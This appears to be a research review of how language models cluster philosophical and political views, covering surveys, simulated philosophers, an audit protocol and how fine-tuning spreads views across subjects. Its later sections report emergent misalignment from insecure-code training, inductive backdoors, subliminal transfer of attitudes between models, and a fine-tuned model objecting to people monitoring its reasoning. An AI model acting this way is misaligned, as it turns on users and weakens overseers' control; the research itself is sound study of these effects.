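In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box ("one-boxing") or also take an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that you would one-box. Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 one-boxed in every run. Because their answers never varied, we can't use them to find a correlation between one-boxing and any other view. But a model might still one-box because it accepts a particular theory of rational choice, and take both boxes if it came to doubt that theory.

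David Freeborn, who built the barometer model of factions, also gave the 2020 survey to several models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that they often agree with each other where philosophers disagree, even though companies advertise contrasting ideologies for models such as Claude and Grok. He warns against calling the models' answers beliefs, because the answers may be inconsistent and can shift with the prompt or under pressure from a user.

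Newer models also agree on a great deal. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a questionnaire with 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, truth and the source of morality, and asked each question ten times. On about half the positions, either every model agreed every time or none ever did. Most of the disagreement was about a few subjects, such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge.

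The one-sentence instruction "You are a philosopher" moved the models towards the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual, and "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards accepting hierarchical authority. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care shifted more than half of the positions. Because that prompt describes a whole worldview, the experiment can't show whether changing one position would have moved the others.

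### Correlations across runs

Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. This also makes correlations across runs uninformative, because the randomness in each conversation is independent. Pairing answers by run number, such as the third answer on God with the third on physicalism, would give a correlation near 0 even if the model treated the claims as incompatible.

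In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) avoided this problem by asking all the questions in one conversation and repeating that conversation many times, so that each conversation counts as one respondent. The study tested four small open models on 143 items adapted from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values.

Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of answers, for the models and for people in several countries, then used the squared differences between matching correlations to measure the distance between the resulting tables. The distance between countries ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). The distance between the models and Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13.

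Models that matched people's average answers did not always match the correlations between those answers. A version of Mistral that reasoned before answering matched average American answers about as well as Western countries match one another, but its correlations were much stronger overall than the American ones, at a distance of 1.62 from them. LLaMA 3 matched the averages less well but the correlations better, at a distance of 1.29. A developer who checked only average answers would have chosen Mistral, even though LLaMA 3 better preserved the way views combine.

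The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these distances suggest, because random errors in the correlations add to the distance. Libovický recommends dozens of runs for a model, and a correlation based on 50 runs is typically off by about 0.14. The human correlations come from at least 1,200 people per country, which brings the typical error down to about 0.03. Earlier answers in a conversation can also influence later ones, so a model's correlations partly reflect its consistency with what it has already written.

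### Simulated philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether models can stand in for real philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their published answers to the 100 questions of the 2020 survey. They then told each model where a philosopher worked and had studied, along with the philosopher's specialisms and interests, and asked for the philosopher's position on each question. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models and a fine-tuned version of one of them.

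The simulated philosophers disagreed with each other less than the real ones did. With answers scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance of the answers to a question was 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated ones, or 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. On ten questions, all of Claude's simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

The models also showed over-correlation between philosophers' specialisms and their views, meaning that these links were stronger in the models' output than in the human data. The strongest was in GPT-5.1's answers, where specialising in philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with holding a biological view of personal identity. Shi and Haupt give 0.29 as the strongest correlation between a specialism and a view in the full survey of 1,785 philosophers. That figure is too low, since specialising in philosophy of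 religion correlates at 0.40 with theism in the same survey. In GPT-5.1's answers this correlation was 0.88, more than twice as strong, yet Shi and Haupt count it as accurately reflecting a strong human pattern.

Part of the exaggeration comes from how Shi and Haupt collected the answers. They turned off random sampling, so each model always gave its most probable answer. Most philosophers of religion are theists, and most other philosophers are not. A model that had learned the exact shares, but always gave the likelier answer, would make every philosopher of religion a theist and every other philosopher an atheist. Its simulated philosophers would show a correlation of 1 between specialty and theism, though the true correlation is lower. The procedure also reduces variance, because it removes the minority from every group. Shi and Haupt suggest that future work should test whether more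 random sampling restores some of the diversity.

This can't explain the result for philosophy of biology. The full survey shows no significant link between specialising in that field and holding the biological view of identity, so the most likely answer should usually be the same for specialists and others. Yet in the four models that showed the effect, specialists were on average 43 percentage points more likely to hold the view. The models were probably responding to the similarity between the words "biology" and "biological". GPT-5.1 similarly linked specialising in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, at 0.89.

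Some of the exaggerated differences do exist among real philosophers. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the average difference was 69 points. In Shi and Haupt's own sample, the difference was only 2 points, but that sample had fewer than five specialists for each of these comparisons, too few to rule out a link.

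The human correlations in an appendix to the study are no evidence that real philosophers' profiles predict their views as well as simulated ones do, so they don't count against over-correlation. The average size of the correlation between a profile feature and a view was 0.10 in the human sample and 0.08 to 0.09 in the models. But only about 53 of the 277 philosophers had answered a typical question, and with that few people, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11.

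Shi and Haupt first wrote that these specialism effects partly drive the loss of diversity. In the April 2026 abstract of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, they describe the effects only as "associated in part with" that loss. The weaker wording is better because they did not test whether removing the specialisms from the prompts restored diversity.

### How much of the mismatch is noise

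Shi and Haupt also measured how closely each model's table of correlations between pairs of views matched the human table, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.16, GPT-5.1 scored 0.09, and the lowest score was 0.04. A second version of the calculation gave scores from 0.02 to 0.11.

These scores look very poor, but 81% of the human answers were missing. If having answered one question made a philosopher no more likely to have answered another, the number who answered both questions in a typical pair would be:

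277 × 0.191 × 0.191 ≈ 10

A correlation based on ten people typically misses its true value by about 0.33. Real correlations between philosophers' views are much smaller than that. The components that Shi and Haupt took as their model, from the full 2020 survey, imply a typical size of around 0.15. Even a model that knew every true correlation would therefore match this human table imperfectly. Its expected score is the square root of the share of the variation in the table that is real:

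√(0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.33²)) ≈ 0.41

Dividing Claude's 0.16 by this ceiling gives about 0.4. The ceiling would be higher if the missing answers came mostly from the same people. With 50 philosophers per pair, close to the most the sample allows, the ceiling would be about 0.72 and Claude's corrected score about 0.2. So noise explains a good part of the mismatch, but the match is still weak after correction.

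The choice of human data reverses one of the findings. Shi and Haupt report that the first six principal components explain 28% to 34% of the variance in the models' answers and 22% in their human sample, and infer that the models disagree along fewer dimensions. But in Bourget and Chalmers's analysis of the full survey, the first six components explained about 36%, more than for any of the models. Their figure may be too high because they estimated the missing answers. Until someone analyses both sets of answers in the same way, it is unclear whether models disagree along fewer dimensions than philosophers.

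### Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

To see whether training could improve the correlations, Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. In each of the 3,434 examples, the preferred response was a philosopher's actual position and the other was its opposite, such as "reject" instead of "accept".

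The results were mixed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's spread of correlations and the human one (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Match between correlations for the same pairs (higher is better) | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Average variance of answers to a question (0.062 among philosophers) | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Strongest correlation between a profile feature and a view | 0.79 | 0.71 |

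The 60% improvement in the top row means only that the model produced about the right number of strong, moderate and weak correlations. They could still be between the wrong views, since swapping the correlation between theism and physicalism with the one between two unrelated views would leave that measure unchanged. The measure in the second row, which does depend on whether the right views are linked, barely improved.

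Meanwhile, the answers became more uniform overall, and after fine-tuning all the simulated philosophers agreed on 15 questions. Diversity increased on some others, including functionalism about consciousness, where there had been very little. Shi and Haupt can't tell whether the overall loss of diversity came from too few examples, overfitting or the training method. The method is a plausible cause because it rewards a model for choosing one position over its opposite, not for matching the share of philosophers who hold each.

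### Other simulated populations

A study of scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, found a similar pattern. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist," from 0 to 100. The prompts gave each physicist's field and experience, and each philosopher's stated position on realism.

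The average ratings were close, differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the simulated ratings clustered around the middle, while many real people gave ratings near 0 or 100, so standard deviations were 12 to 15 points lower in the simulation. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the simulated people were more coherent, scoring 7.7 points higher than real physicists and 5.0 points higher than real philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50.

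That coherence score doesn't distinguish conviction from indifference. It is higher when a person's ratings of realist statements are close to each other and to their reversed ratings of anti-realist ones. Someone who rated every statement 50 would get a perfect score without holding any position. Some of the model's extra coherence may therefore come from its avoidance of extreme ratings.

General surveys provide much better human data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models on the General Social Survey of Americans and the World Values Survey. They measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as political outlook explains. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. These figures correspond to correlations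 of roughly 0.12 and 0.82.

This is one of the most extreme cases. On the American survey, the median exaggeration was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. But most combinations of question and characteristic showed some exaggeration, and it was at least as large in the larger models as in the smallest.

As a possible remedy, Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each possible answer, besides asking for one answer per simulated person. This way, a model could assign a view to most conservatives without assigning it to all of them. The probabilities matched the overall spread of American opinion much better than single answers did, but they still exaggerated the differences between groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median exaggeration was 8 points with single answers and 10 with probabilities. Always choosing the most likely answer therefore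 can't be the only reason that models over-correlate.

The study also shows why accuracy figures need a baseline. On the American survey, the best model predicted 59% of individual answers correctly. A table listing the most common answer among people with the same characteristics did equally well, and a simple statistical model reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 points less accurate than the table.

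The same comparison would help in interpreting Shi and Haupt's results. When the models predicted how strong a philosopher considers the arguments for theism, their typical error was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of the real answers was 0.17, so predicting the average answer for every philosopher would have produced a smaller typical error of 0.41.

### Estimates of how views correlate among people

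A model may be able to predict which views go together even if it performs badly as a simulated respondent. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on social and political subjects. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement, on a scale from 1 to 5, and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. Covering every ordered pair of statements and every possible answer took 20,160 prompts.

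GPT-4o ranked the pairs well, and its estimates correlated at 0.77 with the human correlations. When Ma and Powell kept only pairs of statements with dissimilar wording, the figure was still 0.72, so the model was not relying only on shared words, as GPT-5.1 seems to have done with biology. GPT-4o also predicted individuals' answers fairly well. Given a person's answers to eight similar statements, it predicted the next answer exactly 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a statistical model trained on these people's answers and 29% for chance.

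However, Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o reliably overestimates how closely attitudes are associated. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle, whereas GPT-4o's estimates clustered near −1 and 1.

Their method would exaggerate the correlations even for a perfect predictor. Suppose that two attitudes correlate at 0.4, and that answers to both average 3 and are equally spread out. The best prediction for someone who answers 1 to the first statement is 2.2, because the expected answer moves only 0.4 points for each point on the first. The predictions for the five possible answers, before and after rounding to a permitted answer, are:

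| Answer to one statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction for the other | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Rounded prediction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The top and bottom rows correlate at 0.89. Without rounding, the correlation would be exactly 1, because the predictions lie on a straight line. Real people who gave the same first answer would differ on the second. That variation brings the correlation down to 0.4, and a single prediction leaves it out.

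Ma and Powell tried repeated sampling and asking for probabilities, and report that neither produced much variation or improvement. So GPT-4o may well overestimate the associations too, but the exaggeration in their main results is not a good measure of how much. A better measure would be the slope of the predictions, which is 0.4 in this example both before and after rounding.

### A protocol for auditing a model

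An audit should start with a short list of pairs of positions whose links have different sources. Arguments connect theism and physicalism, politics seems to connect capitalism and a biological view of race, and philosophy of biology and the biological view of identity share little except the reference to biology in their names. The list should also include a pair with no known connection, to show how large a link the test finds by chance.

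The auditor should write out each position in full instead of using a label such as "physicalism". Each question needs about five wordings, including some that state the opposite position, so that a habit of agreeing does not look like a belief. The auditor should also test the model with the instructions it will have in actual use, because one sentence about the model's role can change its answers a lot.

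Conditional questions are the best test of a model's own links, because they work even if its answers never vary. The auditor asks in separate conversations for the model's credence in physicalism, its credence in theism, its credence in theism supposing that physicalism is true, and its credence in theism supposing that physicalism is false. Suppose that the average answers are 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The conditional credences imply an overall credence in theism of:

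0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.19

That is close to the 0.20 the model gave directly, so its answers are roughly consistent. They correspond to a correlation of about −0.25, half as strong as the one among philosophers. If the model had given theism a credence of 0.40, its answers would be inconsistent, and the auditor couldn't infer a joint credence from them without deciding which to discard. The auditor can run a second check by asking for the conditional credences in the other direction.

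The auditor should then ask the model a parallel question about people, such as how likely a philosopher who accepts physicalism is to be a theist. Comparing the two sets of answers can reveal whether the model is copying correlations in people's views. For example, a model might correctly predict that supporters of capitalism are more likely to hold a biological view of race. If its own credence in that view also rises when the auditor asks it to assume that capitalism is the best system, and it can't give a reason that survives scrutiny, it has probably treated the correlation across people as evidence for the view.

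A model may respond to an argument differently from how its stated views suggest, so the auditor should also test for spillover, as Coppock and Green did with newspaper readers. The model reads a strong argument for one position, then answers questions about that position and the others. If an argument for physicalism lowers its credence in theism by about as much as its conditional credences imply, the stated link is affecting its answers. The argument should not mention the other positions, or the model may just repeat what it has read.

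Stated credences vary from run to run, so each question needs repeated runs, each in a fresh conversation at the settings users will have. Ten positions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four conditional questions, two in each direction. Adding one question about each position on its own makes 190 questions. Asking each question in five wordings, 20 times per wording, takes 19,000 prompts, slightly fewer than Ma and Powell used.

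If the auditor also wants correlations across runs, they must ask all the questions in the same conversation and should change the order from run to run. When comparing 50 conversations with the survey of philosophers, the auditor should draw many random groups of 50 philosophers instead of using the whole survey, so that both sets of correlations are similarly noisy. When the model simulates respondents, the auditor should have it give probabilities for each person's answers and check whether it predicts them better than a table based on specialism alone.

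Any comparison with human correlations also needs a noise floor, which is the mismatch between two samples of the same population. To estimate it, the auditor splits the philosophers into two random halves, calculates a table of correlations for each, and measures how well the tables match. With typical correlations of 0.15, two halves of the 2020 survey should match at about 0.95 on the 40 questions that everyone received. Two halves of Shi and Haupt's sample, with about five people per pair of questions, would match at only about 0.08. A model that scored 0.16 against the full survey would clearly be combining views differently from philosophers.

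## Tracing a model's clusters to its training

An audit can show that a model links two philosophical positions, but not where the link came from. A language model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers use smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the base model into an assistant.

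Experiments show that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on many others. The links between philosophical positions may come from how often authors combine those positions in the training text, but this is still an inference.

### How a cluster could enter a model

The simplest way for training to produce clusters is through co-occurrence. If authors who defend atheism often defend physicalism in the same passage, a model that predicts text well will learn to give one a higher probability after the other. The usual measure of co-occurrence for words is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Shogenji used the same ratio to measure coherence. If "atheism" appears in 2% of passages, "physicalism" in 1% and both in 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001 ÷ (0.02 × 0.01) = 5.

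Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used this measure to study stereotypes. They took pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. They compared the associations between the words in the training text with the model's preference for one sentence over the other. In two small open models, the two were correlated from about the 2,000th training step. One of the models acquired most of its stereotypes in the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages changed them little.

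*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often two things, such as a country and its largest city, appear together in the training text and how cleanly the model represents the relation between them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations between words in internet text can produce clusters of related meanings inside a network.

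However, a philosophical position takes at least a sentence to state, and writers often mention two positions together to separate them. Christian materialists write about God and physicalism in the same paragraph because they think the two are compatible. If we only counted words, their work would be the same kind of evidence as an atheist's.

A model could also pick up a cluster by inferring what kind of person wrote a text. Take the earlier example of two equally large camps, one naturalist and one anti-naturalist, whose members side with their camp on each question with probability 0.85. If an author states one naturalist view, the chance that she belongs to the naturalist camp is 0.85, and the chance that she accepts any other naturalist view is:

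0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75

After three such views, it is almost 0.85. This route requires no argument from one view to another, and it works even for views that never appear in the same document. The cues can be stylistic.

A model's clusters also depend on how much of the training text each community wrote. Suppose one community accepts each of two claims with probability 0.9, another accepts each with probability 0.1, and the claims are independent within each community. If each community writes half the text, 41% of authors accept both claims, and the correlation between the claims is 0.64. If the first community writes 90% of the text, 73% accept both, but the correlation falls to 0.39. Over-representing a community can therefore make its package the model's usual answer while weakening the correlation between the claims in it.

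In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of imbalance in English-language training text for three families of open models. The pre-training data contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and two post-training sets contained 4.5 and 6.3. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation between the positions in the training documents and the models' positions was 0.88.

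That figure doesn't show that each model took its positions from its own data. The pre-training sets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably correlate strongly even with a set it wasn't trained on. The study also measured the popularity of each position separately. Two bodies of text could have the same share of support for every policy and still differ completely in which policies the same authors support together.

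The remaining route is post-training that rewards one assistant character. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews earlier research and identifies post-training as the most consistent cause of narrower output. It also reports that post-training makes models more representative of a small, privileged group. Ceron and colleagues could compare the training stages of one model, and found that it leaned the same way on each policy before and after post-training, although the strength of its positions varied. Both findings would make sense if pre-training mostly sets the direction of a model's views and post-training makes the model express them more consistently. If post-training simply favours the most common answer to each question, it will produce a stable package of positions without linking them to one another.

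### Fine-tuning on economics, music and food safety

The most detailed evidence that training on one subject changes views on others comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. Both sets of answers were dry and defensible, and neither mentioned parties or politicians. Another language model wrote both answers to each question together, so that they differed in little except their stance.

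Graham and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models about other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning. A judge model scored each answer on a left–right scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the original GPT-4.1, with negative numbers for a move to the right:

| Training data | Examples | Average change on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning academic economics | 200 | −0.186 |
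| Left-leaning academic economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Comparing the models trained on opposite stances is more informative than comparing either one with the original model. Even training on "balanced" economics answers moved the model to the right, so a comparison with the original mixes the effect of the stance with the effect of training on economics at all. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

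The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. In Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, the changes were only −0.04 and +0.09. On a separate set of opinion questions that needed no judge, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right-coded" direction 47% of the time. After training on academic economics, the right-leaning model chose it 54% of the time and the left-leaning model 42%. This difference is hard to explain as reasoning, because a view about taxes gives no reason to turn either way at a fork. The models had probably connected the economics answers with the political labels, and the labels with the directions. GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers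 seem to have made a similar connection between "biology" and "biological".

The food-safety experiment offers some support for the idea that models infer what kind of author wrote their training text. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate answers to 100 questions, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the content. Training on the rewritten answers moved the model towards credulity by 0.48 on health and 0.44 on religion. It also made the model less willing to challenge users who described dangerous delusions.

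The factual claims hadn't changed, so the voice must have caused the shift. But answers to the control questions also moved by 0.27, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring the wellness tone rather than a change of opinion. The rewritten answers also described food as "pure" or "compromised", words that have their own implications.

Training on classical-music answers in the voice of a snobbish professor had a more mixed effect. The model moved right on race and transgender people but left on the environment. A single left–right scale can't explain that pattern, but it might be explained by the model taking on a particular character.

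Inferring an author probably doesn't fully explain the economics results either. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This reproduced most of the change on economics, but little of the right-leaning model's change on other subjects. In the calculation about the naturalist camp, three cues were enough to identify the author with near certainty, so if fine-tuning only told the model what kind of author to imitate, five examples should have reproduced more of the change. Graham and colleagues leave the cause open, but fine-tuning may strengthen associations that a prompt only reveals, or weaken earlier training that had suppressed them.

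### Consciousness, bird names and insecure code

A study by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), *The Consciousness Cluster*, is the closest to philosophy. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model then expressed opinions that were not in its fine-tuning examples. For example, it said that AI models deserve moral consideration and expressed a negative view of people monitoring its reasoning.

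Some of these opinions are more clearly connected to the trained claim than others. Many philosophers think consciousness is a reason for moral consideration, so a careful reasoner might well link the two. It is less clear why a conscious system should object to monitoring. The model may have learned that link from stories about conscious machines that resent their makers, but the experiment can't show whether it drew on stories, arguments or both.

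Graham and colleagues repeated part of this study. The fine-tuned model scored an average of 31.5% across the opinions tested. The original model scored 27.4% with just some of the training examples in its prompt, so the associations were mostly in place before fine-tuning. Prompting the model to adopt a conscious persona raised the score to 82.3%, so a model playing a character on request may show a much tighter cluster than one trained on a single claim.

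Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated, nineteenth-century names for birds, using training data that contained no opinions. When asked about other things, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Because an old bird name is evidence about when its author lived rather than about modern technology, this is the clearest case of a model generalising from a kind of author.

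Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. Soligo (2025) compared models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Each kind of training changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing that direction made the models behave well again, even when it came from a model trained on different data.

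Training on three unrelated subjects therefore produced much the same internal change. The direction might represent a malicious character, or only a readiness to give harmful answers. A package of philosophical positions could share a direction like this, but these experiments didn't test for one.

### When training spreads less, or in an unexpected direction

Some narrow training changes a model without giving it a recognisable package of positions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of an open model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

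Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways. Both expressed more support for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. They also became less coherent. The coastal model once replied with a sentence about tacos when asked to explain an extreme rating for abortion.

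Without the second model, Terry could easily have concluded from the Southern model's support for gun rights that it had acquired a Southern identity. Graham and colleagues' economics models pass this test on most subjects because the opposite versions moved in opposite directions. Their most alarming results are less clear. The right-leaning model gave more extreme answers to prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, but also to prompts designed to elicit hard-left views, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Part of that rise may come from a general willingness to say extreme things.

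The form of the training data also matters. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on conversations in which someone states liberal or conservative beliefs shifted its answers on other subjects, with smaller shifts on less related ones. Training on documents presenting facts about factory farming, the gig economy or excessive medical treatment changed the model's attitude to those subjects but not its answers to loosely related questions.

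The people in Coppock and Green's experiment responded to opinion pieces much as this model responded to documents. A model trained on facts about factory farming may treat them as evidence about farming, while a model trained to speak as a conservative has to infer the rest of a conservative's views. If this explanation is right, giving a model evidence for a new view should change its other views less than training it to assert the new view.

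Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside four small open models to study how training on one political topic shifts a model's answers on others. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model on one of six topics, such as crime or immigration, then recorded which neurons (the network's individual units) differed most between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on every topic. Copying the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

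This is causal evidence that the models store part of their political stance in neurons shared across topics. But when Zhang and colleagues froze these general neurons during fine-tuning, the spread to other topics fell by only 20% on average. Most of the spread must have occurred through other parts of the network, or through neurons that began to serve the same function. The experiment also can't show how the general neurons arose in pre-training.

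### Why models from different companies agree

Models from rival companies often give the same answers to questions that divide philosophers, and they agree on much else. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user requests that have many reasonable answers, such as requests for ideas. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar responses. Requests for ideas have no single correct answer, so something more general than philosophical argument must be making the models alike.

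Similar training text is one likely cause. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training sets didn't overlap, and the models still expressed almost the same positions on policy. Companies that each collect their own text from the web can end up with the same imbalances. Similar text can't explain the uniformity on its own, because the web contains plenty of disagreement and a base model learns to reproduce it. Plausibly, similar text makes the same answer the most common one in each base model, and post-training then makes each assistant give that answer nearly every time. Some evidence supports each step, but the combination remains an inference for philosophical questions.

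Models may also learn from each other. Some developers train on text that other models wrote, and the web now contains a lot of it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text from one family of models can pass on an attitude, such as a liking for Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, to another family. This shows that copying is possible, but not how much of the agreement between models comes from it.

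The models might also agree because they have all followed the best arguments to the same conclusions. Comparing base models with their finished versions would help to test this explanation. If base models already favour the same positions when they answer without reasoning, the agreement doesn't depend on working through the arguments. The explanation becomes more credible if agreement appears only after models reason at length, and disappears when someone removes a key argument from the prompt.

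Models can share a general outlook and still differ a lot within it. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey and found that most fell in the half of the map that stresses self-expression, but far apart from one another.

More specifically, Freeborn found that models' positions tend to match those of "Bayesian rationalists" (a mostly online community interested in probability and decision-making) and effective altruists (who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), according to Northeastern University. For example, the models favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat. He suggests training data and system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as possible causes.

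Other results only partly fit this. The models that always one-boxed in Newcomb's problem agreed with prominent rationalists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. But none of the models on the same dashboard would push the man off the footbridge, although utilitarianism, the most popular moral view among effective altruists, normally favours doing so. Safety training could have produced that exception.

Even a close resemblance between the models' positions and those of effective altruists and rationalists wouldn't show that these communities influenced the models. Both communities write a great deal online, often about the questions in the survey, so their writing may be over-represented in the training text. But post-training could also lead to similar positions without that writing, by rewarding impartial concern for others and explicit weighing of evidence. System prompts are a weaker explanation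 for agreement between companies, since each company writes its own. A developer could test the influence of the communities' writing by training a small model without it and checking whether the resemblance disappears.

### An experiment on co-occurrence

The missing experiment would change how often two positions occur together in training text, keep everything else the same, and measure how strongly the model links them. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) provides a precedent from grammar. Speakers learn to avoid some phrases partly because they keep hearing a conventional alternative. When a model's fine-tuning text contained the conventional phrase more often, the model avoided the other phrase more.

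In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to an experiment on values. They trained two copies of a base model on different sets of invented documents, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the model trained on it then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion. The other attributed them to a liking for American things, and the model trained on it took more pro-American political positions.

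So the documents a model reads before learning a view can determine which other views come with it. But Li and colleagues' documents stated the connection and gave reasons for it. A model might respond to stated reasons but not to the mere fact that authors tend to hold two views together, and that difference is central to whether a model should have a cluster.

To isolate co-occurrence, a researcher could start with two positions that have no obvious connection. One might be that vague words such as "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, and the other that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem. The researcher would then generate 10,000 short essays by fictional authors, each of whom states a view on both questions without connecting them. Three versions of the collection would differ only in how authors combine their views:

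| Version | Accept both | Accept only sharp boundaries | Accept only one-boxing | Reject both | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive link | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| No link | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Negative link | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | −0.6 |

In every version, 5,000 authors accept each position, so popularity can't explain a difference between the trained models. Every essay also discusses both subjects, so the subjects appear together equally often across versions and only the combination of views varies.

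The researcher would train copies of one base model on each version, mixed with ordinary text, then give all the copies the same post-training. They would then use the audit's conditional questions to measure how far each copy links the two positions in its own credences, and the parallel questions about people to measure how far it predicts authors will combine them.

If the model's answers about authors follow the table but its own credences don't, it has learned a fact about a population without adjusting its credences to match. If its credences follow the table too, co-occurrence alone is enough to link the positions. The researcher could also fine-tune each copy to assert sharp boundaries and check whether its view of Newcomb's problem changes.

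Two variations would test the other explanations. In the first, each author would state the two views in separate essays written in a recognisable style. If the link remained, it would have to come from the model's representation of the author. In the second, the "no link" collection would include an argument from one position to the other. Comparing the resulting link with the one from the positive version would show whether the model is influenced more by arguments connecting the positions or by the positions appearing together.

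Each version of the model needs several training runs, because runs differ by chance. If the difference between a model's two conditional credences typically varied by 0.05 from run to run, five runs of each version would give the gap between two versions a standard error of about 0.03, so a true gap of 0.10 would be fairly easy to detect.

A test that stopped before post-training could overstate the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on 230,000 documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The documents affected answers to closely related questions, but the effects tended to disappear on less similar tests and after training in reasoning. On several conversational tests, both kinds of document improved behaviour, perhaps because both drew attention to the same subject. A co-occurrence experiment would avoid that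 confusion by covering the same subjects in every version.

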